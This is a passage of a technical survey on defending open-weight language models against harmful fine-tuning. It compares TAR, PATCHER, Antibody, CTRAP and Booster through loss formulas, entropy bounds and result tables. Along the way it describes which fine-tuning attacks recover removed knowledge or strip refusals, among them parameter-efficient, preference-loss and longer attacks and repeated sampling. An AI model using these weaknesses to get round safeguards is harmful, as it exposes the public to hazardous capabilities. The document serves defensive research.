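Here h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the binary entropy, and r now denotes the distribution over the other |V| − 1 tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Since H(r) is at most log(|V| − 1),

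H(p) ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) log(|V| − 1)

The right-hand side falls as q rises above 1/|V|, so a minimum entropy implies a maximum q. For Llama 3, |V| is 128,256 and log(|V| − 1) is about 11.76. The right-hand side is just over 11 nats at q = 0.09 (0.30 + 10.70) and 10.91 nats at q = 0.10. If the entropy is at least 11 nats, the correct token therefore has a probability of at most about 0.09, and the attacker's cross-entropy at that position is at least 2.4 nats.

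High cross-entropy does not guarantee high entropy. If a model assigns probability 1 − ε to one wrong token and ε to the correct token, then as ε → 0 its cross-entropy −log ε grows without limit while its entropy h(ε) falls to zero.

The entropy bound also holds for averages over a passage. Because its right-hand side is a concave function of q, an average entropy of 11 nats limits the average probability of the correct token to the same 9%. An average that high also limits how many tokens the model can predict with certainty. No position can exceed 11.76 nats, so at most 6.5% of positions can have zero entropy.

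The guarantee weakens quickly below the maximum. At an entropy of 9 nats, the correct token can have a probability as high as 29%, and at 6 nats, 55%. The argument therefore requires the attacked model's output to stay close to uniform, and the bound applies only to the text and attacked weights on which the entropy was measured.

Other losses limit the model's confidence more directly. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) penalizes the logit margin, the gap between the largest logit and the average one. With a margin of m, the most likely token has a probability of at most e^m/|V|, because the sum of the exponentials in the softmax is at least |V| times the exponential of the average logit. For Llama 3, a margin of 9.35 gives the same 9% limit as 11 nats of entropy. The loss requires only a maximum and a mean, and its gradient stays nonzero near the uniform distribution. *Constrained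 Entropic Unlearning* considers this gradient an advantage because it makes training converge faster, but *BLADE* argues that applying a gradient to tokens the model has already forgotten only causes damage. When *BLADE* substituted the logit-margin loss into its own method, the model collapsed completely, although the same loss had worked well with the controls designed for it.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues that maximizing entropy over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary, so its method flattens only the highest logits. If the ten most likely tokens have equal probability, none can exceed 10%, which is almost the same limit on q. But the entropy could be as low as 2.3 nats (log 10), and the attacker would have a shortlist of ten tokens that may well include the correct one. Near-maximum entropy over the full vocabulary rules out such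 a short list.

### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity model against 26 fine-tuning attacks and the other two models against 24 each. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and the attacks differed in data, optimizer, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and batch size. Two of the biosecurity attacks used a hazardous dataset that the defender had never trained on. The researchers ran every attack three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The last column of the table gives the share of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy that the attacks failed to recover, where chance is 25%.

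| Blocked subject | No defense | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Above-chance accuracy still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 78% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 91% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 83% |

The paper's first version, which tested earlier TAR models against 28 attacks, reported similar post-attack averages of 31.3%, 27.6% and 29.5%. TAR resisted attacks much better than MLAC-AR did on the same model, but it lowered general accuracy by roughly 8 to 13 points.

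TAR was weaker against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR doesn't withstand the two attacks of this kind in the biosecurity set. All six attacks simulated during training updated every weight, so the training never covered parameter-efficient methods. If both attacks had restored the full 70.5%, the other 24 would still average about 32%. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning is common and takes relatively little compute.

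Tamirisa and colleagues expect that simulating parameter-efficient fine-tuning attacks during training would fix the problem. They cite their result with a recipe that switches from benign to harmful text. Adding it to the training pool lowered accuracy after the corresponding real attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. This result is encouraging, but it is not a close precedent, because the added recipe changed only the attacker's data, whereas parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes which weights can be updated.

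### Entropy before and after the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a baseline called Max Entropy, which maximizes entropy on harmful text and minimizes cross-entropy on benign text, using the current weights without simulating an attack. Before any real attack, it looked almost as safe as TAR, with 33.2% accuracy in biosecurity. In the paper's first version, Max Entropy's accuracy after the attacks averaged 60.1%, about 10 points below the undefended model and nearly 29 points above the TAR model tested there. The attacks restored roughly 70% of the accuracy that Max Entropy had removed.

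Besides the simulated attack, the two methods differ in that TAR starts from the Random Mapping safeguard. This doesn't explain the gap, because Random Mapping alone resisted the attacks about as poorly as Max Entropy did, with accuracy rising from 27.3% to an average of 61.6%, and leaving it out of TAR barely changed post-attack accuracy. Compute is harder to rule out as an explanation. TAR's 750 simulated attacks add up to 48,000 inner steps, whereas Max Entropy trained for 600 steps, the better of the two lengths the researchers tried.

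Independent experiments support the view that making a model uncertain before an attack offers little protection. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on wanted and unwanted skills, such as English and Korean respectively, or addition and multiplication. They then maximized entropy on the unwanted data without simulating an attack. In arithmetic, the model kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction but fell to 1.3% on multiplication and division. Fine-tuning quickly restored the unwanted skills.

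A second experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why. They trained an "oracle" model without the unwanted data, then trained two other models to reproduce its outputs. One started from random weights, and the other from a model that already had the unwanted skill. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly. In a 500-step attack, the model that started from random weights learned the skill about as slowly as the oracle, but the other relearned it much faster. Their outputs had been nearly identical before the attack, so the difference lay in what the weights still contained.

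An output-based loss on unattacked weights, whether it scores entropy or error, cannot distinguish a model that has lost the skill from one that has it but doesn't show it. A simulated attack reveals some of this difference, because a model with the skill still in its weights will recover it during the inner loop and produce low entropy. TAR is limited, however, because it also measures outputs. Weights that produce high entropy after 64 steps of attack could still contain knowledge that a longer or different attack would recover.

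### Incoherent answers instead of refusals

A model that perfectly satisfied the entropy objective would produce random tokens on hazardous biology text, whereas a well-designed assistant would decline and perhaps explain why. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps accuracy on the blocked subject low after an attack, accuracy on the retained subjects is also low. The attacked model has therefore lost general ability, not just knowledge of the blocked subject.

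They reply that keeping the attacked model useful is the attacker's problem. This is a good answer for malicious attackers, who gain nothing from gibberish, but a legitimate developer whose training data happens to include some of the blocked material could also end up with a broken model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also show that ordinary adaptation can work. Fine-tuning two TAR models on economics text raised their economics accuracy by 4 to 5 points and restored little or none of the blocked knowledge. A medical or agricultural dataset would be a harder test, because those subjects are much closer to biology than economics is.

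TAR models also may not always respond with noise. Hossain and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.38 for TAR after harmful fine-tuning, well above the undefended model's rate, while four other defended models had rates of about 0.09 to 0.13. But TAR also has a version that trains directly for refusal, so this figure is weak evidence about the effect of the entropy objective alone.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) instead trains models to have low entropy on sensitive questions, because a model with varied answers may reveal the forgotten fact if someone samples it often enough. If entropy is at least 11 nats at every position, the chance of sampling a particular ten-token answer is below one in ten billion. At 6 nats, the chance could be as high as about one in 400. Raising entropy only partway could therefore leave a model that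 leaks the fact under repeated sampling.

*Token Buncher* (2025) also lowers entropy on harmful requests, to resist reinforcement learning attacks, in which the attacker has the model generate answers, scores them, and reinforces the highest-scoring ones. This works only if the answers vary, so the attacker has little to reinforce if the model gives nearly the same response every time. A model that produces uniform noise might also resist this attack, because none of its answers would score highly. However, Tamirisa and colleagues trained and tested TAR only against supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies the text to imitate.

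### High entropy and missing knowledge

TAR computes entropy on passages of text, but high entropy there does not stop someone from getting hazardous knowledge out of the model, which is what the defender cares about. Suppose each correct token has a probability of 9% and the rest is spread evenly over the other tokens. The entropy is 11 nats, close to the maximum, yet the correct token is more than 10,000 times as likely as any other. An attacker who always picks the most likely token would recover the passage word for word. Standard WMDP scoring compares only the logits of the four answer letters, so a model could also have almost maximum entropy and still answer every question correctly.

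The Max Entropy baseline scored 50.0% in chemical security before any attack, slightly above the undefended model's 47.8%, which is a practical reason for concern. Either the training failed to raise entropy on the harmful text, or it did so without affecting the model's ability to answer questions about the subject.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the first public TAR model scored near chance in the standard question format but above 45% in another. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to their benign instruction data, which contained a significant amount of the material they wanted to block, so the retain loss preserved some of the knowledge that the entropy loss was supposed to suppress. The weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model.

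A defender can reply that the knowledge doesn't have to be gone, because the threat model assumes an attacker with limited compute. The defense succeeds if that attacker can't extract anything useful, even if traces remain in the weights. On this view, high entropy is a training signal, and the near-chance accuracy after attack is the evidence that it works. The strength of that evidence depends on the range of questions and attacks tested. Max Entropy's score of 33.2% before attack shows that a low score means little until someone has tried to fine-tune the model.

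## Keeping refusals, or breaking the model, after the attack

A defender can require the attacked model to keep refusing harmful requests, or let the attack succeed in a way that ruins the model, instead of aiming for high loss or high entropy on harmful text. Both fit the template that Zloczower and colleagues describe and differ only in the penalty on the attacked weights.

The best argument for preserving refusals is that it protects legitimate developers. If some harmful material slips into their training data, they should still end up with a working model that declines dangerous requests, whereas TAR's entropy version could leave them with a broken one. But the harmful knowledge stays in the weights, so an attacker who gets past the refusals can use all of it.

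### Preference for refusals as the objective

In the version of TAR that protects refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues replace the entropy loss with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair consists of a refusal s and a harmful answer h to the same harmful prompt x. The tamper-resistance loss is the average over such pairs of

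L_TR(θ′) = −log σ( β · m ), where m = log [ p′(s|x) / p₀(s|x) ] − log [ p′(h|x) / p₀(h|x) ]

Here p′ is the probability that the attacked model gives to a whole answer, and p₀ is that answer's probability under a fixed reference model. Tamirisa and colleagues use the model with its original weights as the reference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the margin m. Compared with the reference model, the attacked model has shifted toward the refusal and away from the harmful answer if the margin is positive.

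The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the margin m is zero, and it approaches zero as m grows. Its derivative with respect to m, −β σ(−βm), also approaches zero. The defender therefore stops increasing the margin once it clearly favors refusals, unlike a defender who raises unclamped cross-entropy.

The simulated attacker fine-tunes for 64 steps on harmful answers from a public dataset of conversations, at one of three learning rates. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 100 outer rounds with a tamper-resistance weight of 0.1, both far lower than in the entropy version. They then fine-tuned the defended model on benign instructions for 100 steps to restore some of its general ability.

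By the end of the outer loop, refusals scored higher than harmful answers in nearly every comparison at every step of the simulated attack, so the defender had met the training objective.

### What happened under real attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues then ran five real attacks. Each made ten passes through Toxic-DPO, a set of 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. This took roughly 170 to 340 steps, depending on the batch size. They measured attack success with prompts from HarmBench and conversational ability with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades multi-turn conversations out of 10. The table compares three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Representation rerouting is a defense against jailbreaks that changes how the model internally represents harmful requests.

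| Model | MT-Bench before attack | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR, refusal version | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR's post-attack success rate was 8.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary refusal training (63.9% versus 72.5%), according to both results tables in Tamirisa and colleagues' paper. The paper's text gives different figures, 61.7% for TAR and above 77% for the baselines, which would be a gap of more than 15 points.

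The small gain came with large drawbacks. The MT-Bench score fell by 1.8 points, and the success rate before any fine-tuning more than doubled, so the released model was easier to misuse through prompting alone. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that their priority was resistance after tampering, and suggest starting from a stronger safeguard such as representation rerouting. The final 100 steps of benign fine-tuning may have contributed to the higher success rate, since even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

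### Why a satisfied loss did not produce refusals

The margin is relative, so the loss can fall even when the refusal becomes less likely. Suppose the attacked model gives the refusal a tenth of its original probability and the harmful answer a thousandth. The margin is then log 100, or 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49.

The loss also compares only two fixed texts, whereas attack success depends on what the model writes when it generates text freely. A model that has become unlikely to write one particular answer to a harmful request may still comply in other words.

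The real attacks also used a different dataset from the simulated ones and ran for several times as many steps. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore measured the win rate under favorable conditions, even though they used conversations that the simulated attacker had not trained on. They didn't test which of these differences mattered most. They also didn't report a run with more outer rounds or a larger weight, so the modest result may reflect light training as much as the choice of DPO.

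### PATCHER: practicing safe answers at the attacked weights

PATCHER, the method proposed in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, uses a simpler objective. It trains the attacked model directly on safe answers with ordinary cross-entropy and uses harmful answers only in the inner loop. Training alternates between two stages.

1. The simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for 300 steps. The defender stores the total change in the weights, δ = θ′ − θ, called the attack vector.
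2. The defender trains θ for 1,000 steps while holding δ fixed. It then computes a new attack vector and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all.

The defender's loss is

L(θ) = α · CE(θ + δ; D_safe) + (1 − α) · CE(θ; D_safe)

where D_safe contains harmful prompts with safe answers. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack and the second trains it to do so before. There is no separate retain loss on benign tasks.

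PATCHER uses the usual first-order approximation of holding the displacement δ fixed, but keeps the same δ for 1,000 defense updates instead of one. The whole procedure therefore needs 4,500 attack steps, whereas a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense updates would need 4.5 million.

The stored vector becomes outdated as θ changes. The researchers prove that, for small learning rates, reuse adds about η² · M₋ · M₊ · T · k to the bound on the relative gradient error, where T is the length of the attack and k is the number of updates that share a vector. Because η is squared, this term is small compared with the error from the first-order approximation, as long as k isn't too large. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, so the proof supports the design without guaranteeing the result. In practice, longer reuse noticeably weakened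 the defense. On one set of harmful requests, post-attack success was 8.8% with 200 updates per vector, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000, the setting used for the main results.

The weight α balances the two terms. As the researchers raised it from 0.1 to 1, attack success fell steadily, and accuracy on a benign task stayed about the same over a wide range. At α = 1, however, training could become unstable and produce a model that wrote incoherent answers. The loss then depends only on θ + δ, so nothing in it requires the released weights θ to work, which may explain the instability and incoherence. The training curves fit this explanation. At high values of α, the loss on safe answers became much lower at the displaced weights θ + δ than at θ. The researchers chose α = 0.5, where the two losses were nearly equal.

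### PATCHER's results

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Each default attack fine-tuned every weight for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model fulfilled, for three sources of harmful training data and three sets of test requests. PATCHER's simulated attacks used data from BeaverTails, so the other two sources test whether the protection extends to other harmful data.

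| Attack data | Test requests | Plain refusal training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | AdvBench | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| | BeaverTails | 38.8% | 79.6% | 18.1% |
| | HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 93.5% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| | BeaverTails | 29.8% | 72.1% | 18.8% |
| | HEx-PHI | 66.6% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | AdvBench | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |
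| | BeaverTails | 25.2% | 76.7% | 15.7% |
| | HEx-PHI | 71.1% | 92.8% | 57.3% |

PATCHER beat plain refusal training in every comparison, but its advantage shrank when the attack data came from a different source than the data used in training. With Toxic-DPO, which Tamirisa and colleagues also used for their real attacks, PATCHER lowered attack success on AdvBench by less than 5 points. A model trained to give safe answers after one kind of harmful fine-tuning seems to give them less reliably after another kind.

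The size of the effect also depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. The rates above are based on scores from Qwen3-Max, a language model. For attacks with BeaverTails data, they average 51.1% for plain refusal training and 20.9% for PATCHER, a gap of 30 points. When the researchers rescored those attacks with four other language models, PATCHER's rate was still lower every time, but by only 3 to 6 points, mostly because these judges rated far fewer answers from the model with plain refusal training as harmful. A student who labeled 650 responses agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's harmful verdicts, depending on the test set. This agreement is reasonable support for Qwen3-Max's scores, but it doesn't explain why the benefit was so much smaller with the other judges.

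PATCHER shows that an attacked model can remain both useful and safer. After the mixed attacks, the PATCHER model solved math problems about as well as a model with plain refusal training. It also resisted three kinds of prompt-based jailbreak better than the refusal-trained model. By contrast, TAR's refusal version made its model easier to jailbreak before any fine-tuning.

PATCHER's protection weakened when the attack differed from those simulated in training. At one less favorable learning rate, the average attack success rate reached 64%, compared with 80% for plain refusal training. Against attacks that began with a preference loss instead of cross-entropy, PATCHER did no better overall than plain refusal training, with average rates of 42% to 45% compared with 41% to 47%. A preference loss directly lowers the probability of refusals, which PATCHER's simulated attacks never did.

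### A higher harmful loss that nobody asked for

During the simulated attacks, cross-entropy on the harmful task was higher for PATCHER than for plain refusal training, even though the defender's loss contains no harmful answers. The researchers call this surprising and suggest that training on safe answers at the attacked weights implicitly raises the harmful-task loss along likely attack trajectories.

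Part of the effect arises because probabilities sum to 1. If the attacked model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, all other answers share the remaining 1%. Any particular harmful answer then has a total loss of at least −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over a 100-token answer, however, that is only 0.046 nats per token. The model could assign a low probability to the opening words of the harmful answer and predict everything after them almost perfectly.

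Reliable refusal therefore doesn't require a high average loss, let alone a loss plateau. This agrees with Tamirisa and colleagues' remark that their DPO objective need not flatten the attacker's loss. The attacker's loss curve is thus a poor measure of this kind of defense, and researchers have to judge it by what the attacked model writes.

### Why the comparison with TAR is weak

TAR did worse than plain refusal training in all nine rows of the table. However, the TAR baseline differed in several ways from Tamirisa and colleagues' recipe for refusals, so this result is not strong evidence against their method.

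The PATCHER researchers used the official TAR code with DPO, but set the tamper-resistance weight to 4.0. Tamirisa and colleagues report using 0.1 for refusals, and 4.0 only for two of the models that block hazardous knowledge. This 40-fold increase could easily damage a model. The PATCHER researchers' TAR baseline also used batches of 4 examples instead of 64, so each 64-step simulated attack covered 256 examples rather than 4,096, but it ran for 250 outer rounds instead of 100.

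The starting model differed too. TAR is meant to reinforce an existing safeguard, and Tamirisa and colleagues began with a chat model that already refused harmful requests. The PATCHER researchers deliberately began with models that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and they don't describe giving the TAR baseline a safeguard first. DPO also measures preferences relative to its reference model, so a positive margin means less when the reference seldom refuses.

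A test on Llama-3-8B avoids some of these problems. Training TAR at that size ran out of memory, so the researchers attacked a checkpoint from TAR's developers instead. That checkpoint did better than plain refusal training on AdvBench (80.8% versus 90.7%) and HEx-PHI (76.2% versus 91.3%), but worse on BeaverTails (64.8% versus 48.3%). PATCHER did better than both, with rates of 56.4%, 55.5% and 26.0% respectively. This is better evidence in PATCHER's favor, although the TAR checkpoint came from different training data and a different version of Llama 3. None of these experiments changes only the outer-loop objective, so they can't show whether cross-entropy on safe answers is better than DPO.

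### Antibody: limiting the attacker's first step

A defender can also try to preserve refusals by making the first harmful update ineffective. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, add a penalty on how far the harmful loss can fall within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

The method estimates the minimum with a single step of length ρ against the harmful gradient. A small L_sharp means that the harmful loss is nearly flat around θ, but the loss could still be low. A second loss, on refusals, is meant to keep the harmful loss high. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the method also trains the model to give a generic refusal after the simulated step.

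The weight on the penalty changes during training. If g_a and g_s are the gradients of the refusal loss and of L_sharp, and ξ is the step size, the defender moves against g_a + λ_t · g_s, with

λ_t = max{ 0, ξ − (g_s · g_a) / ‖g_s‖² }

The penalty switches off when refusal training is already flattening the harmful loss fast enough. If λ_t is constant, the update is the same as in Booster, an earlier defense that penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step.

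Only this first stage applies to open weights. The second reduces the influence of suspicious examples during the customer's fine-tuning, so it only works when a company controls the training. Antibody's headline results use both stages, so they don't show how well a released model would resist with only the first.

### CTRAP: letting the attack ruin the model

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that selective defenses fail because a capable model can quickly relearn whatever the defender removed. In a test on Llama-2-7B, two unlearning methods slowed harmful fine-tuning at first, but within about 400 steps the loss was close to an undefended model's. The paper instead proposes a "collapse trap", which makes harmful training destroy the general ability needed for relearning.

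The defender picks a fixed token e, in this case the word "error", and defines a collapse loss on ordinary conversations:

L_collapse(θ; D_general) = average of −log p(e | preceding text)

This loss is low when the model predicts "error" at every position, whatever the conversation is about. The defender then takes one simulated harmful step of size η and minimizes

L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse( θ − η ∇L_harm(θ); D_general )

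The first term trains the released model to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones. The second asks that a single step toward harmful behavior also be a step toward writing "error". For a small step,

L_collapse(θ − η ∇L_harm) ≈ L_collapse(θ) − η · ∇L_harm · ∇L_collapse

The defender can't lower L_collapse(θ) much, because the released model has to hold normal conversations. But the defender can increase the product of the two gradients, so that the update that teaches harmful answers also teaches the model to collapse.

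The desired result is a collapsed model, which puts almost all its probability on one token. This is nearly the opposite of what TAR's entropy objective aims for, but both kinds of model are useless to an attacker.

Yi and colleagues attacked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with parameter-efficient fine-tuning on up to 500 examples, either all harmful or mixed with benign data. An automated classifier judged 4.0% of responses from models defended with CTRAP harmful on average, compared with 25.1% for ordinary safety training and 17.5% for the best competing defense. One of the CTRAP responses began with three ordinary words and then repeated "error" to the end. The classifier counts such output as harmless, which is fair for a defense that aims to make the model useless after an attack.

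The results fit less well with the claim that collapse deepens as harmful training continues. A deepening collapse should lower the share of harmful responses, but on Gemma2-9B that share rose from about 2.5% with 100 to 300 harmful examples to 7.2% with 400 and 11.3% with 500. The last figure is still far below the 65.5% for ordinary safety training with 500 examples. Longer attacks in a later retest by Zloczower and colleagues also recovered harmful behavior.

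The paper is inconsistent about whether triggering the trap should raise or lower the collapse loss. The training formula minimizes this loss, so it should fall when the trap is triggered. But Yi and colleagues treat a sharp rise during harmful fine-tuning as evidence that the trap has worked, and elsewhere describe a high collapse loss as the goal. The repeated "error" output is consistent with the formula. The plotted curves may show some other measure of lost ability, but as labeled they can't confirm the mechanism.

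The method also needs careful tuning. With 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose to about 12% when the simulated step was ten times smaller than the default, and to about 11% when it was five times larger.

### When a legitimate user springs the trap

A collapse trap can also damage the model when an honest user fine-tunes it, because the trap responds to the direction in which the weights move, whatever the user intends. By the same approximation as before, a benign update with gradient g changes the collapse loss by about −η · g · ∇L_collapse, so the update will damage the model if g overlaps with the direction that the defender has tied to collapse.

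Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on three benign tasks. After fine-tuning, its average accuracy on classifying the sentiment of film reviews was 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for ordinary safety training. On sorting news articles it was 84.9%, compared with 85.6%, and on grade-school math both methods averaged 40.7%. The trap appears to stay inactive when the data is clean and has little to do with the harm.

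That leaves out the users most likely to trigger the trap. Someone training a content-moderation model needs examples of abuse, and a security company may need examples of malicious code. Their updates could resemble the simulated harmful step much more closely than updates from sentiment labels do. Yi and colleagues report that the trap also activated in their experiment with mixed data, though more gradually. A developer who overlooked a few harmful examples in a large dataset could therefore end up with a partly damaged model.

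A company that runs the fine-tuning can screen the data, warn the customer and start again from the original weights. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model may see only that its answers have become worse. The defender could document that harmful fine-tuning is meant to break the model, and visible failure is arguably better than a loss of refusals that the user doesn't notice. But the collapse objective still leaves that user no way to get a working model, which a refusal objective is meant to provide.

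## Scoring one point or the whole attack trajectory

After choosing what to measure, such as cross-entropy, entropy or preference for refusals, a defender must choose where along the simulated attack to measure it. Let θ_k be the weights after k attack steps, so that θ_0 is the released model, and let ℓ_k be the defender's loss at θ_k. The main published methods use four rules.

| Where the defender measures | Tamper-resistance loss | Example |
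|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | ℓ_K | PATCHER |
| Every step | (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_K) / K | MLAC |
| Snapshots | average of ℓ_k over selected steps, such as 4, 8, …, 64 | TAR |
| First drop | L(θ_0) − L(θ_1), where L is the harmful-task cross-entropy | Booster |

### Endpoints, averages and snapshots

Endpoint scoring needs the least compute of any way to use a long simulated attack, because the defender runs K attack steps and then computes a single gradient. But a real attacker can stop at any time, and a defender who checks only step 64 doesn't know whether the model was already useful to the attacker at step 20. PATCHER has this gap because it trains on safe answers only at the start and end of a 300-step attack.

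MLAC averages the harmful loss over all K steps of the attack rather than scoring a single step. This amounts to training against an attacker who might stop after any step, and it requires computing an extra loss and gradient for each one.

As a compromise, Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to score only some of the points along an attack, for example every fourth step, which saves computation. One long attack includes many shorter ones, since the first 20 steps of a 64-step attack are themselves a 20-step attack. Sixteen separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 inner steps, whereas sixteen snapshots of one attack take 64. TAR also adds each snapshot's gradient to a running total, which avoids holding the intermediate calculations for all the snapshots in memory at once.

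Every snapshot is evaluated on the same held-out batch of harmful text, as in MLAC. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so using a new batch at each step would add noise to the loss. The snapshots are still not independent, because they share one dataset, one learning rate and one path through the weights, and an unusual path would make all sixteen scores unusual in the same way.

It is unclear how much the snapshots contribute to TAR's resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the initial safeguard, the loss weight, the pool of simulated attacks and the length of the inner loop, but not which steps of the attack they scored.

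### Different trajectories with the same average

Suppose a defender measures the attacker's cross-entropy at four points along an attack and gets 40, 3, 2 and 2 nats, an average of 11.75. A second model that gives 11.75 at all four points has the same average, but it keeps the attacker at roughly the level of a blind guess throughout, while the first model stops resisting almost immediately. A defender who maximizes the plain average has no reason to prefer the second model.

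The table compares these two trajectories with two others under five scoring rules. The defender wants a high value in every column except the last, where it wants a low one.

| Attacker's loss at four points | Average | Average, clamped at 11.76 | Minimum | Endpoint | First drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 3, 2, 2 | 11.75 | 4.69 | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| 11.75, 11.75, 11.75, 11.75 | 11.75 | 11.75 | 11.75 | 11.75 | 0 |
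| 2, 2, 2, 11.75 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 2 | 11.75 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Method that uses the rule* | MLAC | MLAC-AR | none known | PATCHER, on safe answers | Booster |

Clamping the loss at log|V|, or 11.76 nats for Llama 3, removes most of the reward for the spike. The loss of 40 counts as 11.76, and the average falls to about 4.7. The defender can then improve its score only by raising the loss at the other three points.

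Near its maximum, a clamped average behaves almost like a minimum, because no single snapshot can fall far below it. If the maximum is 11.76 and sixteen snapshots average 11.7, their combined shortfall is 16 × 0.06, or 0.96 nats, so the loss at every snapshot is at least 10.8. The same reasoning applies to TAR's entropy objective, because entropy can't exceed 11.76 even without a clamp. An average far from the maximum gives no such guarantee. An average of 6 could mean a moderate loss at every snapshot, or a maximal loss at half of them and almost none at the others. In practice, the clamp did not prevent the early recovery that Tamirisa and colleagues observed with cross-entropy.

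The endpoint rule gives the second and third trajectories the same score, although an attacker facing the third model could stop before the loss rises. The first drop does not distinguish the plateau at 11.75 from the trajectory of a model that already predicts harmful text well and has nothing left to learn, because it is zero for both.

The minimum over steps fits the threat model best, because an attacker who saves checkpoints can keep the best one. Yet none of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues describe scores the worst step of a simulated attack. Some, such as Vaccine, do train against a worst case, but over small disturbances to the model rather than over the steps of a trajectory. One practical obstacle is that the gradient of a minimum comes from a single step, and the worst step can change from one round to the next. A soft minimum would reduce this problem by giving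 every step some weight and the lowest losses the most:

−τ · log [ (1/K) Σ exp(−L(θ_k)/τ) ]

Here τ is a positive constant that sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. With τ = 1, the spike scores about 2.5 and the plateau scores 11.75. It is an open question whether a defender could train a large model on this score.

### Booster and the size of the harmful gradient

*Booster* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) penalizes how quickly the harmful loss falls instead of rewarding a high loss. The method is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, but it changes the model before that fine-tuning begins, so it also applies to weights intended for release.

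Let g be the gradient of the harmful-task cross-entropy L at the current weights θ. The simulated attacker takes one step of fixed length α in the direction that lowers L fastest. The defender minimizes

L_align(θ) + λ · [ L(θ) − L(θ − α g/‖g‖) ]

where L_align is the ordinary loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. For a small step, the change in L is approximately the product of the gradient and the displacement:

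L(θ − α g/‖g‖) ≈ L(θ) − α (g · g)/‖g‖ = L(θ) − α‖g‖

The bracket is therefore approximately α‖g‖, so Booster penalizes the length of the harmful gradient, or how steep the harmful loss is at the released weights.

Huang and colleagues use the usual first-order approximation, under which the penalty contributes

λ · [ ∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ − α g/‖g‖) ]

to the update. This shortcut does little harm here. The omitted term describes how the direction g/‖g‖ turns as θ changes, and a slight turn away from the steepest direction barely alters how far the loss falls. The difference between the two gradients is also approximately αHg/‖g‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and this is exactly the gradient of α‖g‖. The defender gets the information it needs from two ordinary gradients. With the gradient of the alignment loss, that makes three per update, and training took 1.86 hours instead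 of 0.54.

Scoring a difference also makes training more stable. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximize cross-entropy after the simulated step, but the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. Booster's penalty doesn't reward that kind of explosion, because it stays the same if the harmful loss rises by the same amount before and after the step. For the same reason, it doesn't require the loss to be high. In their experiments, the Booster model's harmful loss started lower than that of a model with ordinary safety training, but then fell more slowly.

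The penalty also covers only the immediate neighborhood of θ. If M bounds the curvature of the harmful loss, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η can lengthen the gradient by a factor of at most 1 + ηM. With ηM = 0.01, the gradient can't double within 64 steps, but after 500 steps it could be almost 145 times as long. In this worst case, a loss that is nearly flat at the start can become steep later. Popular optimizers such as Adam make the problem worse because they rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradient. A uniformly smaller gradient therefore doesn't shorten the steps, and the attacker can leave the flat region about as quickly as before.

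### Booster's results in 2024 and afterwards

Huang and colleagues reported large gains. In their default test, the customer's dataset had 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were film reviews to classify. They fine-tuned small matrices added to the model for 20 passes through the data. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automated classifier judged unsafe.

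| Model | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
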